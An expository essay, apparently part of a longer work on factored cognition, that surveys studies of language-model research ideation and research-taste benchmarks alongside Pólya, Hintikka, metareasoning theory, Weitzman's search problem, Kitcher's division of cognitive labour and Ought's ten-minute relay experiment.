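A language model can propose sensible ideas without a specially designed notation. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from experts in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and the system removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. More than 100 researchers wrote or reviewed ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the model, judged its ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

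The researchers then tested whether the ideas were any good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 of them to other researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each doing the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas had come from then scored the projects out of ten:

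| Score | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on every measure and finished slightly behind. With only 19 expert ideas and 24 from the model, the final differences could be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain why the scores of the model's ideas fell so much more than those of the experts' ideas.

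This is partly because the model proposed studies that were too ambitious. Six of its ideas needed human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced the judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. A bigger reason was that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". The later reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

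In most cases, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the model's ideas, those that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting afterwards. This is a problem for a supervisor who wants to choose among proposed subquestions by reading them, since even experts were poor at predicting which ideas would turn out well.

The ideas were all about prompting language models, and each had to fit into three months, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of research. The model is also more than two years old. In the August 2026 run on the zeta function, an instance of a much newer Claude abandoned the question it was given and found a better one.

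*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models propose with the range in published papers, rather than only rating single ideas, because a model could write many good proposals of the same few kinds. It also cites evidence that reviews written by models focus on technical correctness and cover novelty less than expert reviews do. If so, a tree that used models to choose its questions might favour safe ones.

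*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) maps how each question in a research project grows out of earlier results, using the work of Si and colleagues as an example. They first asked whether models could produce ideas as good as those of experts. That study showed how subjective it is to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, which led them to ask whether highly rated ideas produce better research. They had already proposed this second study in the paper that reported the first. The second question was easy to think of after the first study, which had required more than 100 researchers.

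## Can exploration be reduced to asking what to try next?

Si and colleagues arrived at their second study by asking what the first had taught them. Anyone can ask that about any project without knowing how the project will turn out. Supporters of factored cognition suggest that a worker who sees no way to split a problem should ask a similar meta-level question, meaning one about how to work on the problem, such as which approaches might work or why the last attempt failed. She would then pass it to another worker like any other subquestion.

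### A chessboard on three levels

The mutilated chessboard is a good test, because the useful idea is missing from the puzzle. Number the rows and columns from 1 to 8, and cut off the corners (1, 1) and (8, 8). Three workers might then proceed like this:

| Worker | What the worker receives | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | The puzzle | Places 30 dominoes in ten different ways, always with two squares left bare. She sees no useful split and asks Ben what else to try. |
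| Ben | The puzzle and Anna's ten layouts | Suspects that no covering exists but can't see how to prove it. He asks Carla how people prove that an arrangement is impossible when there are too many to check. |
| Carla | Ben's question and nothing else | Replies that it often helps to look for something all the failed attempts have in common, and then to work out why. |

Ben now has a question he can hand to a fourth worker, Dev, who receives only the ten pairs of bare squares. One pair is (1, 2) and (3, 4), and another is (2, 1) and (5, 6). Dev notices that the row and column of every bare square add up to an odd number. Nobody has mentioned colour, but Ben can finish from there because every domino covers one square with an odd sum and one with an even sum, and both missing corners had even sums.

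Carla could help without knowing that the problem involved a chessboard, but Ben needed the layouts. If Anna had told him only that ten attempts had failed, he would have had nothing to send to Dev. Her notation mattered too. If she had numbered the squares from 1 to 64, row by row, the two pairs above would have become 2 and 20, and 9 and 38, which mix odd and even numbers. Dev would probably have found no pattern, especially if nobody had told him the board was eight squares wide. Anna had to choose a notation before anyone knew what it would need to show.

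This example also gives Carla the right answer on her first attempt. She might instead have told Ben to try a smaller board, or to assume that a covering exists and look for a contradiction. Both suggestions are sensible, but Ben would have had to try each one to find out how much it helped.

### Pólya's questions

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya collected advice of this kind in *How to Solve It* (1945). He wanted teachers to have questions that would help a stuck student without giving away the solution, so he chose ones that apply to almost any problem:

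- What is the unknown, and what conditions must it satisfy?
- Do you know a related problem?
- Could you state the problem differently?
- If you keep only some of the conditions, how much can the unknown vary?
- Should you introduce an auxiliary element?
- Have you used all the information?

One of Pólya's examples is to draw a square inside a triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other sides. In a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (12, 0) and (4, 8), it is hard to satisfy all the conditions at once, but squares are easy to draw if we drop the condition about the right-hand side. A square with sides of 2 has its top right corner at (3, 2), and one with sides of 4 has it at (6, 4). These corners lie on a straight line from (0, 0), which meets the right-hand side at (7.2, 4.8), so the square we want has sides of 4.8. Pólya's question about dropping a condition doesn't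 mention squares or triangles, but it leads to a good subquestion, which is where the fourth corner goes as the square grows.

The student still has to decide which condition to drop. Alan Schoenfeld, who studied how people learn mathematics, argued that each of Pólya's suggestions is a label for a family of techniques. "Try a special case" might mean evaluating a formula for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, or choosing a polynomial that is easy to factorise. Someone who knows only the label may not think of either.

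Schoenfeld also found evidence that meta-level questions help. His *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) reports on more than 100 recordings of students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened. In his own course, Schoenfeld kept asking students what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help, and these students became much less likely to persist with a bad approach. Anyone could ask those questions without knowing the solution. But Schoenfeld's students also learned particular techniques, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

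### Permitted questions and good ones

Jaakko Hintikka's interrogative model treats inquiry as a game in which the inquirer either draws a conclusion from what she knows or questions a source, such as a witness or an experiment. Definitory rules determine which moves she may make. For example, she may ask who stole the horse only after establishing that somebody stole it. Strategic rules concern which moves are good. A chess beginner may know all the definitory rules and still play badly because he hasn't learned the strategic ones.

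Hintikka liked to illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes. In "Silver Blaze", a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. Was there a dog in the stable? Did it bark? Whom does a watchdog not bark at? The answers show that the dog knew the visitor well. The police could have asked all three questions and answered them easily.

Factored cognition consists mostly of definitory rules about what workers may ask and see. A meta-level question is a request for strategy, and Hintikka's work suggests that no answer to it will be complete. He argued that, if every question receives a true answer, choosing the best next question is essentially the same as choosing the best next step in a proof. There is no mechanical method for choosing that step in every case.

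He also argued that you can properly judge only a whole strategy, since the value of one move depends on the moves that follow it. For example, asking whether the dog barked is useful only if someone then asks what its silence means. A supervisor who scored each question separately might well discourage Holmes from asking about the dog.

### Who chooses the meta-level question?

Ben decided to ask about impossibility proofs, although he could have asked a dozen other things. If he needed advice on that choice too, he would have to ask someone which meta-level question to ask, and the adviser might need advice as well. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument in 1949 against the idea that acting intelligently always means first consulting a rule. People can also consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so doing that intelligently would require another rule, and so on, and nobody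 would ever act. Ryle concluded that people must have skills they can use without consulting anything.

A tree of workers can stop the regress in the same way if every worker follows a standard routine. If the routine is a list of 40 general questions, a worker can ask all 40 and doesn't have to choose. Three rounds produce 40³ = 64,000 lines of inquiry, which is a small number for HCH. The hard part is then recognising the few that are productive. That was easy for Dev because the pattern was obvious once he looked at the right numbers, but most lines of inquiry don't end so clearly.

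The routine can also improve. Ought considered having programs propose splits and storing strategies that had worked so that later workers could reuse them. A worker at the bottom of a large tree might then start with the results of millions of earlier attempts. This is a strong reply to the regress for familiar kinds of problem, and Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that models can learn to split such problems with few resources. The reply is weaker for a problem that needs a strategy nobody has used before. A system can try to invent new strategies, as Lenat's Eurisko did, but some routine still has to guide the invention. The mathematical theory of metareasoning addresses how long to deliberate before acting.

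### Telling an expert from an impostor

Even if a good strategy exists somewhere in the tree, the worker who needs it may not be able to tell that it is good. A critic of HCH raised this problem in an online discussion of one of Wentworth's research plans. Suppose you know too little about a subject to distinguish a real expert from a prestigious fraud. You probably also know too little to tell who could choose an expert for you, and adding another adviser above that one doesn't help, for the same reason. The critic concluded that this limits what HCH can do, not just how efficiently it can do it.

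A defender replied that the person at the top doesn't have to choose one expert or one way of splitting the question. She can pass the question unchanged to many teams, have them try different approaches, and have other teams criticise the results. HCH is so large that it could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. The critic answered that the person at the top would still have to think of organising the work like this and then make the checking useful. She couldn't tell from watching the teams whether they had missed an important question unless she already knew what it was. The defender thought a carefully chosen group of people would probably handle this well, but agreed that nobody could be certain beforehand.

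The objection depends on how well you can test the experts. Suppose you ask an adviser 20 yes-or-no questions whose answers you will soon be able to check. An impostor who guesses has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right, so you can recognise an expert without being one. In mathematics, the adviser can give you a proof and you can run a proof checker on it. But if the adviser recommends a research programme whose results will take ten years, you have no such test. You could test the adviser on shorter projects, but an adviser who is good at those may be bad at the longer one.

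### Choosing experiments with a scoreboard

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems choose what to try next, an ability they often call research taste. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is for choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is for choosing how to work on it.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) mainly tested the tactical kind in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested described an experiment in words, a separate coding model carried it out and reported the results, and the tested model then chose the next experiment. The coding model was the same in every run. This continued for up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip, or 120 hours in all.

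Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is like reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

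The experiment also shows that one worker can choose what to try while another does it. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, did about as well directing the separate coder, whose code it never saw, as it did working alone. But the model that chose the experiments stayed on the problem throughout the run and could read its own notes and all the earlier reports, so it had far more context than Ben or Carla.

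Jaffe and Sherburn found signs that extra deliberation helps. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, but the uncertainty range included no gain. In these runs, it often predicted an experiment's result in numbers and wrote down what would make it stop early, habits similar to those Schoenfeld described.

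The problems seem to have required little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from the models, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either. Of those, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published methods, and 8% changed one of the methods. So the benchmark is good evidence that models can choose well among known ideas, but it provides little evidence about how they would find something like the colours on the chessboard.

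### Choosing proposals without one

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to strategic taste by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the correct answer was whichever one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. All the other models scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain their results.

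The researchers' judgments had to be revised and filtered before they could serve as a standard. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. At first, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Each researcher then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

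The 77% therefore measures agreement on unusually clear cases. The models also had no partner to talk to. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another commenter calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

The models judging the proposals often focused on how well each one answered its question about a research problem, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points. The sample is small, but the mistake matters for meta-level questions because a tree of workers needs someone to notice when the question itself is poor.

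Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well models carry out tasks on their own. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so the results don't reliably show which models are better.

Feedback is probably a large part of why models did so well on one benchmark and so badly on the other. A model choosing experiments could try an idea, see a score and choose again, whereas a model comparing proposals had to judge them without seeing any results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback on four of their problems by hiding the scores and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall was statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts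 had been able to see their scores. The models usually built their own tests when the scores were hidden, but Opus 4.5's tests were often poor guides to the real score.

The two benchmarks differ in more than feedback. One has an objective standard while the other relies on opinion, and people had days for the experiments but minutes for the proposals. The author who joined the discussion of *TASTE* considered it an open question whether a model that learns good taste on tasks with scores will also have it on tasks without them. The same author doubted that training on one kind of hard-to-check research helps much with other kinds, because models would probably already be much stronger if it did.

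## How should limited reasoners divide their search effort?

A model that receives a score after each experiment still has to decide which idea to test next and when to stop. The theory of metareasoning puts a value on each further piece of thinking. Economists and philosophers have studied the related questions of which option to investigate first and how to divide a search among many people.

### When is more thinking worth its cost?

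The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that a reasoner should value a computation by how much it improves her final choice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision, assuming she continues computing in the best way afterwards, minus the cost of all that computing. If she will do only one more computation, c, this becomes

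value of c = E[maxᵢ μᵢ(c)] − maxᵢ μᵢ − cost of c,

where μᵢ is what she now expects action i to be worth, and μᵢ(c) is what she will expect once she has seen the result of c.

Suppose a mathematician can use a familiar method worth 50 to her or a new one that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 70. The new method's expected value is 45, so without further thought she picks the familiar one. She could first do a calculation that would tell her what the new method is worth, but it would take time worth 4 to her. She would then be equally likely to switch and get 70 or stay with the familiar method and get 50, for an average of 60. The calculation therefore has a net value of 60 − 50 − 4 = 6. If the new method could be worth only 20 or 45, the calculation would have a net value of −4, because it could never change her choice.

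The one-step formula goes wrong when a single result can't change her mind but two can. Suppose the new method is worth 100 if two lemmas are both true and nothing otherwise. Each lemma has an even chance of being true, independently of the other, and testing each one takes effort worth 3. The familiar method is now worth 60.

- Before any test, she expects 25 from the new method.
- If she tests one lemma and it is true, she expects 50, which is still less than 60. The one-step value of a test is therefore −3.
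- If she plans to test the second lemma whenever the first is true, she will find that both are true a quarter of the time. Her choice is then worth 70 on average and the tests cost 4.5, so the plan gains her 5.5.

Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that the one-step rule may stop computing too early, but never continues when the best policy would stop. Stopping early is a particular danger with insight problems, because people's sense of how close they are to the answer barely rises until they have it.

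Calculating the exact value of a computation means considering every possible result, the best next computation after each one, and so on. With 30 yes-or-no tests, each of which can be positive, negative or not yet run, there are 3³⁰ situations to evaluate, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies have settled for approximate solutions or small problems. A crude approximation can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

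Hay and colleagues also found that, on average, the best policy does no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example with two lemmas, perfect information would be worth 10, so the limit is 10/3, or about 3.3 tests. The plan above uses 1.5. The limit applies only to the average. If the evidence stays evenly balanced, the computation done under the best policy can cost more than the decision was worth. Using the limit also requires a rough estimate of the value of perfect information, which you may not have for an unexplored problem.

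### Deciding how to decide

If choosing the best computation takes too much effort, you could first decide how much effort to put into choosing, but that decision takes effort too. The same regress appears in Ryle's argument about consulting rules. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asked whether the regress makes it incoherent to say that a limited reasoner picks the best way of deciding.

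In one of his examples, a person chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. Whether the number is prime is already fixed, but she doesn't know the answer. She could guess or try to calculate it. She may not know how long the calculation would take, so she could first buy a book of algorithms, but she may not know whether the book is any good. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which she could try to reduce in further ways.

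Lipman arranged these options in levels. The lowest level contains the two payments, the next adds ways of choosing between them, the next adds ways of choosing among those, and so on. Even infinitely many levels may not include everything, because someone could plan to do a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, without end. That plan isn't on any numbered level, so Lipman put it on a new level above all of them and continued from there. He proved that this process eventually stops producing anything new if there is a limit on how many kinds of uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The model then contains every option the person sees, including every way she sees of improving her view, so it is consistent to say that she takes the option that looks best to her.

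The levels are a way for the economist to build the model, and the person doesn't have to climb them herself. So the regress doesn't make the theory of limited reasoning incoherent. But Lipman's proof gives little practical help to someone who is stuck, because it takes her perceptions as given and doesn't show how to construct the final model. When Ben was working on the mutilated chessboard, he would have asked whichever question looked best to him, and the theorem wouldn't have made a question about colour look any better.

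Lipman also pointed out that the form in which someone knows a problem can affect what she does. Someone with 45,000 options will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but she may not notice if the better one is in row 20,000. How Anna numbered the squares mattered for the same reason.

### Which idea to try first

Suppose you have a list of ideas and a rough sense of how likely each is to work. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, described this as a problem about closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown size, though you know the odds of each possible size. You may open as many boxes as you like, in any order, but you keep only the best prize.

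Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, z. If c is the cost of opening the box and X is the prize inside, z is the number that satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

Each box has a value z. If you already had a prize worth z, your average gain from opening the box would equal the cost of opening it. The best strategy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest z until you have a prize worth more than the z of every box still closed.

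Take two ideas that each cost 5 to investigate:

| | Chance of success | Prize | Expected prize minus cost | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 20% | 100 | 15 | 75 |
| Safer idea | 50% | 60 | 25 | 50 |

For the long shot, 5 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so z = 75. For the safer idea, 5 = 0.5 × (60 − z), so z = 50. It is better to start with the long shot, even though it looks worse on average, because if it succeeds you can skip the safer idea and its cost. If you start with the safer idea and it succeeds, the long shot is still worth trying, because a 20% chance of gaining another 40 is worth 8 and costs 5. You would always pay for both. The average prize is 44 in either order, but the average cost is 9 if you start with the long shot and 10 if you start with the safer idea, so the average net gain is 35 or 34.

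The gain was also small in Weitzman's own example of a research department with two possible technologies. One was cheaper to develop, quicker, less risky and better on average, but starting with the other gave a slightly higher expected payoff, 56.3 compared with 55.9.

This advice applies only if you can try the second idea afterwards. Someone who can investigate only one idea should choose the safer one. A worker with 15 minutes might sensibly avoid the long shot, even though investigating it first would be better for the tree she belongs to. Whoever assigns the work has to make that choice, because the worker can't make it well from her position.

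Weitzman listed many features of real research that his rule leaves out. Three of them matter a great deal here:

- **The options are known.** New opportunities may turn up during the search. Economists have extended the rule to searchers who can pay to look for more boxes, but the searcher still needs some idea of how likely she is to find good ones. Nobody placing dominoes has a box labelled "colour".
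- **The odds are known.** This is the easiest assumption to relax. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values still give the best strategy for many ways of learning the odds during the search.
- **The results are independent.** In research, one failed proof often shows why several others would fail too. Weitzman thought it plausible that you should favour boxes that tell you about other boxes, but saw no simple rule for doing so except in the most elementary cases.

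Weitzman's rule also assumes that you must open a box before you can take what is in it, but a researcher can adopt a method without testing it first. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, explain that when you can take a box unopened, no simple ranking of the boxes is always best.

An example from Hay and colleagues shows why. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and checking either one subtracts 0.2 from your payoff. If these are the only options, it is better to check A first. If there is also a third option that is certain to be worth 1, it is better to start with B.

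This is a difficulty for a tree in which each worker sees one idea and rates how urgently it should be investigated. The right order can depend on what else is available, so no method of scoring ideas in isolation will always produce it. The parent worker would need to see the odds and prizes themselves.

### Searching a list without talking

The obvious way for several searchers to check a list of candidates is to divide it. Ten people who each take a different tenth of the list will find the right candidate about ten times as fast as one person. If they all start at the top and can't communicate, they will check the same candidates in the same order and save no time. Copies of one model that receive the same prompt could easily duplicate each other's work in a similar way.

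They can do much better by choosing at random in the right way. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, imagined an endless row of boxes with a treasure in one of them, where the earlier boxes are the more urgent ones to check. In their method for ten searchers, each picks two of the first 11 boxes at random, then two more from the first 22, then two more from the first 33, and so on, never opening the same box twice herself. With k searchers, the search is faster than a single searcher's by a factor of

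(k/4)(1 + 1/k)²,

and they proved that no method without communication can do better:

| Searchers | Speed-up with perfect division | Speed-up without communication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.025 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 250.5 |

When searchers don't coordinate, adding a second one hardly helps, but a large group is only about four times slower than it would be with perfect coordination. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016) reports that this factor falls to about three if the treasure is placed at random instead of by an adversary.

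The random method is also hard to disrupt. If 100 of the 1,000 searchers drop out at the start, the other 900 are still about 225 times as fast as one. Under perfect division, if one searcher drops out and nobody takes over her share, her boxes stay closed forever. Perfect division also requires everyone to agree on the exact order of the list. If one of two searchers mistakenly inserts an extra box into her list, the two together can miss infinitely many boxes.

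In factored cognition, then, isolating workers does little harm when there is a list to search. A parent worker can number the candidates and give each child a range, and even if she can't, the search takes only about four times as long. But this assumes that each searcher recognizes the treasure on sight and can open a box in a single step. Many research ideas take several people weeks to evaluate.

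### Why everyone shouldn't work on the best idea

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher considered how a community should divide its effort among approaches like these. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. Being rational, they all choose X-rays, and the structure remains unknown.

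More people make an approach more likely to succeed, but each extra person usually adds less than the one before. In one version of the model, n people have a probability p(1 − e^(−rn)) of succeeding, where p is the chance that the approach would work with unlimited staff and r measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that only one approach can work. If there are N people and the approaches have prospects p₁ and p₂, the best number to put on the first is

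n = (rN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2r.

If there are 20 chemists, with r = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays and p₂ = 0.3 for models, the formula gives 13.5, so about 13 should use X-rays and 7 should build models. This split gives them a 58.8% chance of finding the structure, compared with 51.9% if they all use X-rays.

Kitcher argued that ambition could lead a community to such a division, even if each person would otherwise choose the better method. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist may then prefer the less promising method because it has fewer competitors. With the numbers above, two of the 20 would switch to building models, and nobody else would gain by following them. The community's chance of success would rise to 55.5%, recovering about half of what it was losing.

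Kitcher saw the same benefit in stubbornness. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that continents could not move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thought this was better for geology than if everyone had given up, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

Copies of one model may be more like the first group of chemists. They share the same judgment, so if each picks the approach that looks best, they may all pick the same one. A tree doesn't need prizes to prevent this, since a parent worker can assign some of her children to the second-best approach, but she must estimate each approach's prospects. Kitcher's chemists knew those odds, which he defended as an idealisation. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the model's behaviour, so it can't support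 the claim that prizes produce the best division (summarised in *Division of Cognitive Labor*).

Reasoners can also spread out too far. Kitcher's second version of the model covers approaches that need a critical mass of people. Suppose ten people are enough to realise an approach's full prospects. Five people achieve half of them, but one person achieves only 2.8%. Twenty people can give two approaches a full trial. If they each try a different approach instead, and only one approach can work, their total chance of success is at most 2.8%. In such a field, if a tree gave a separate worker 15 minutes on each of a thousand ideas, the workers could report that none was promising, even if a larger team would have succeeded with one of them.

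Deliberately looking for novel approaches need not be the best strategy for researchers. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued this in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, against earlier work by Weisberg and Muldoon.

### Can sharing results do harm?

Once people have chosen different approaches, they have to decide how much to tell one another. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in 2007 that a community can sometimes do better by sharing less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with the example of doctors who have an old drug and a new one:

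1. The old drug works half the time, and everyone knows this. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and gives her preferred drug to 1,000 patients.
3. She updates her opinion using her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with, and then chooses again.
4. The simulation ends when everyone prefers the old drug, or when everyone is almost certain that the new one is better.

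If every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run of results can persuade all of them to abandon the new drug even though it is better. Nobody then collects any more evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly, and someone is more likely to keep testing the new drug. Doctors in a ring take longer to agree, but they more often settle on the better drug.

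Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with many other settings and found that the advantage usually disappeared. With ten doctors, it was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time and zero at 52.5%. In 1,000 trials, luck typically moves the number of successes by about 16. A drug that works 50.1% of the time gives only one extra success on average, while a 52.5% drug gives 25, so a misleading batch is much less likely with the 52.5% drug.

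Larger groups also have less to gain from isolation. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, full communication led to the right answer 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for the ring. But the fully connected group took an average of 20 rounds to agree, and the ring took 1,977.

Sharing less therefore helps when there are few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the options. Some hard research may be like that, and Rosenstock and colleagues mention an experiment in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better on more difficult searches. But they suggest better remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing both options, or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. A tree could do either without hiding results from its workers, so Zollman's model is a weak reason to isolate them, though it is a good reason not to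 make the whole tree abandon an approach after one discouraging result.

### One long attempt or many short ones?

Anyone running a language model on a hard problem faces a similar choice between letting one attempt run for a long time and starting many separate attempts. If an attempt of t hours succeeds with probability p(t), and you have T hours of computing in total, the chance that at least one independent attempt succeeds is

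1 − (1 − p(t))^(T/t).

Suppose you have 12 hours, and an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding within one hour, 10% within three hours and 25% within twelve. Twelve one-hour attempts give you an 11% chance of success, four three-hour attempts give you 34%, and one twelve-hour attempt gives you 25%. An hour is usually too short to succeed, but after three hours, starting again gives you a better chance than continuing.

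AlphaGeometry2 and the Checkers Jumping experiment suggest that adding breadth often stops helping before the problem is solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved most of the problems that needed extra points only by building each suggestion on earlier results. In Checkers Jumping, adding more votes on single moves never completed the puzzle, while predicting further ahead usually did. Both systems still ran many searches or calls in parallel.

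The benefit of longer thinking is less clear in open-ended research. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of extra deliberation was inconclusive. In the August run on the zeta function, the two workers who supplied the central ideas each worked for hours, but nobody gave the same briefs to many workers for 20 minutes each.

The formula also assumes that attempts fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance of solving the others, so an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. If failures were independent, at least one of 50 attempts at a problem would succeed 99.5% of the time. Here, 50 attempts solve only about half the problems. More attempts don't help with the rest, which need a different model, a different prompt or information that the earlier attempts didn't have.

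## Can short-lived workers build on one another's discoveries?

A failed attempt at a problem often turns up something that would help the next attempt. Someone who keeps working on the problem remembers it. In factored cognition, one worker has to write it down before her time runs out, and another has to read it before he can use it.

### A week to catch up

Paul Christiano discussed this difficulty online in 2018 with Vaniver, a writer on AI safety. Vaniver argued that many searches have a "wide" state, in which the searcher keeps in mind where she is, where she has been, and what she has concluded about where to go next. Sometimes a short record captures all of this. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, stores its whole state in one table of numbers, so a worker could do one step and hand the table to someone else. Vaniver expected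 creative work in science and engineering to be different. A scientist might need a week to digest everything so far, only to be replaced by another who also needed a week.

Vaniver also doubted that the branches of a tree could stay separate. Suppose several workers each search part of a game. If one of them learns something that changes how everyone should judge positions, the others need to hear about it while they are still searching. But a worker in a tree reports only to her parent.

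Christiano replied that nobody has to hold the whole state, because the tree can spread it over many workers. If a theory says that reality is the only thing that satisfies conditions A and B, one worker can be responsible for A and another for B. He argued that people can pass on anything they can formalise, including calculus, which someone had offered him as a counterexample. In his view, intuition mainly lets an expert reach results faster than by following the formal rules. A worker who needs a result from another branch can have her own subtree repeat that branch's work. This would be extremely wasteful if anyone ran the whole tree, but in iterated amplification a trained model replaces most of it.

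He granted that a skill learned through practice may exist only in the learner's brain, where short questions can't get at it. The tree would then have to learn the skill again from the evidence. He called it an open question whether spreading the state would work, and asked for examples of scientific understanding that many short-lived people could not share.

Calculus is a finished theory, though, and Vaniver was worried about unfinished ones. Halfway through a search, much of what a researcher knows is tentative, such as "this looks promising, but I don't trust the third step". She could write these judgments down too, but the notes would soon get long.

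Suppose each worker has ten minutes, must read all the earlier notes, and leaves notes that take one minute to read. The first worker has ten minutes for new work, the second has nine, and the eleventh has none, so the project stops after 55 minutes of new work. If each worker has an hour instead, the project continues for 60 workers, who do 1,830 minutes of new work. Six times as much time per worker allows about 33 times as much new work. This model assumes that nobody ever shortens the notes, which is too pessimistic. Another participant in the discussion thought that workers who lived for about a week might manage if they needed only a day or two to catch up.

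### Ten minutes each

Ought tested something similar between September and November 2018. It recruited programmers for a relay on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program to solve. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared notes document and code editor, then handed both to a player who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

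The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. One volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 48 hours amounted to only 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, and just 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. Many chains therefore ended in less time than one person might have needed.

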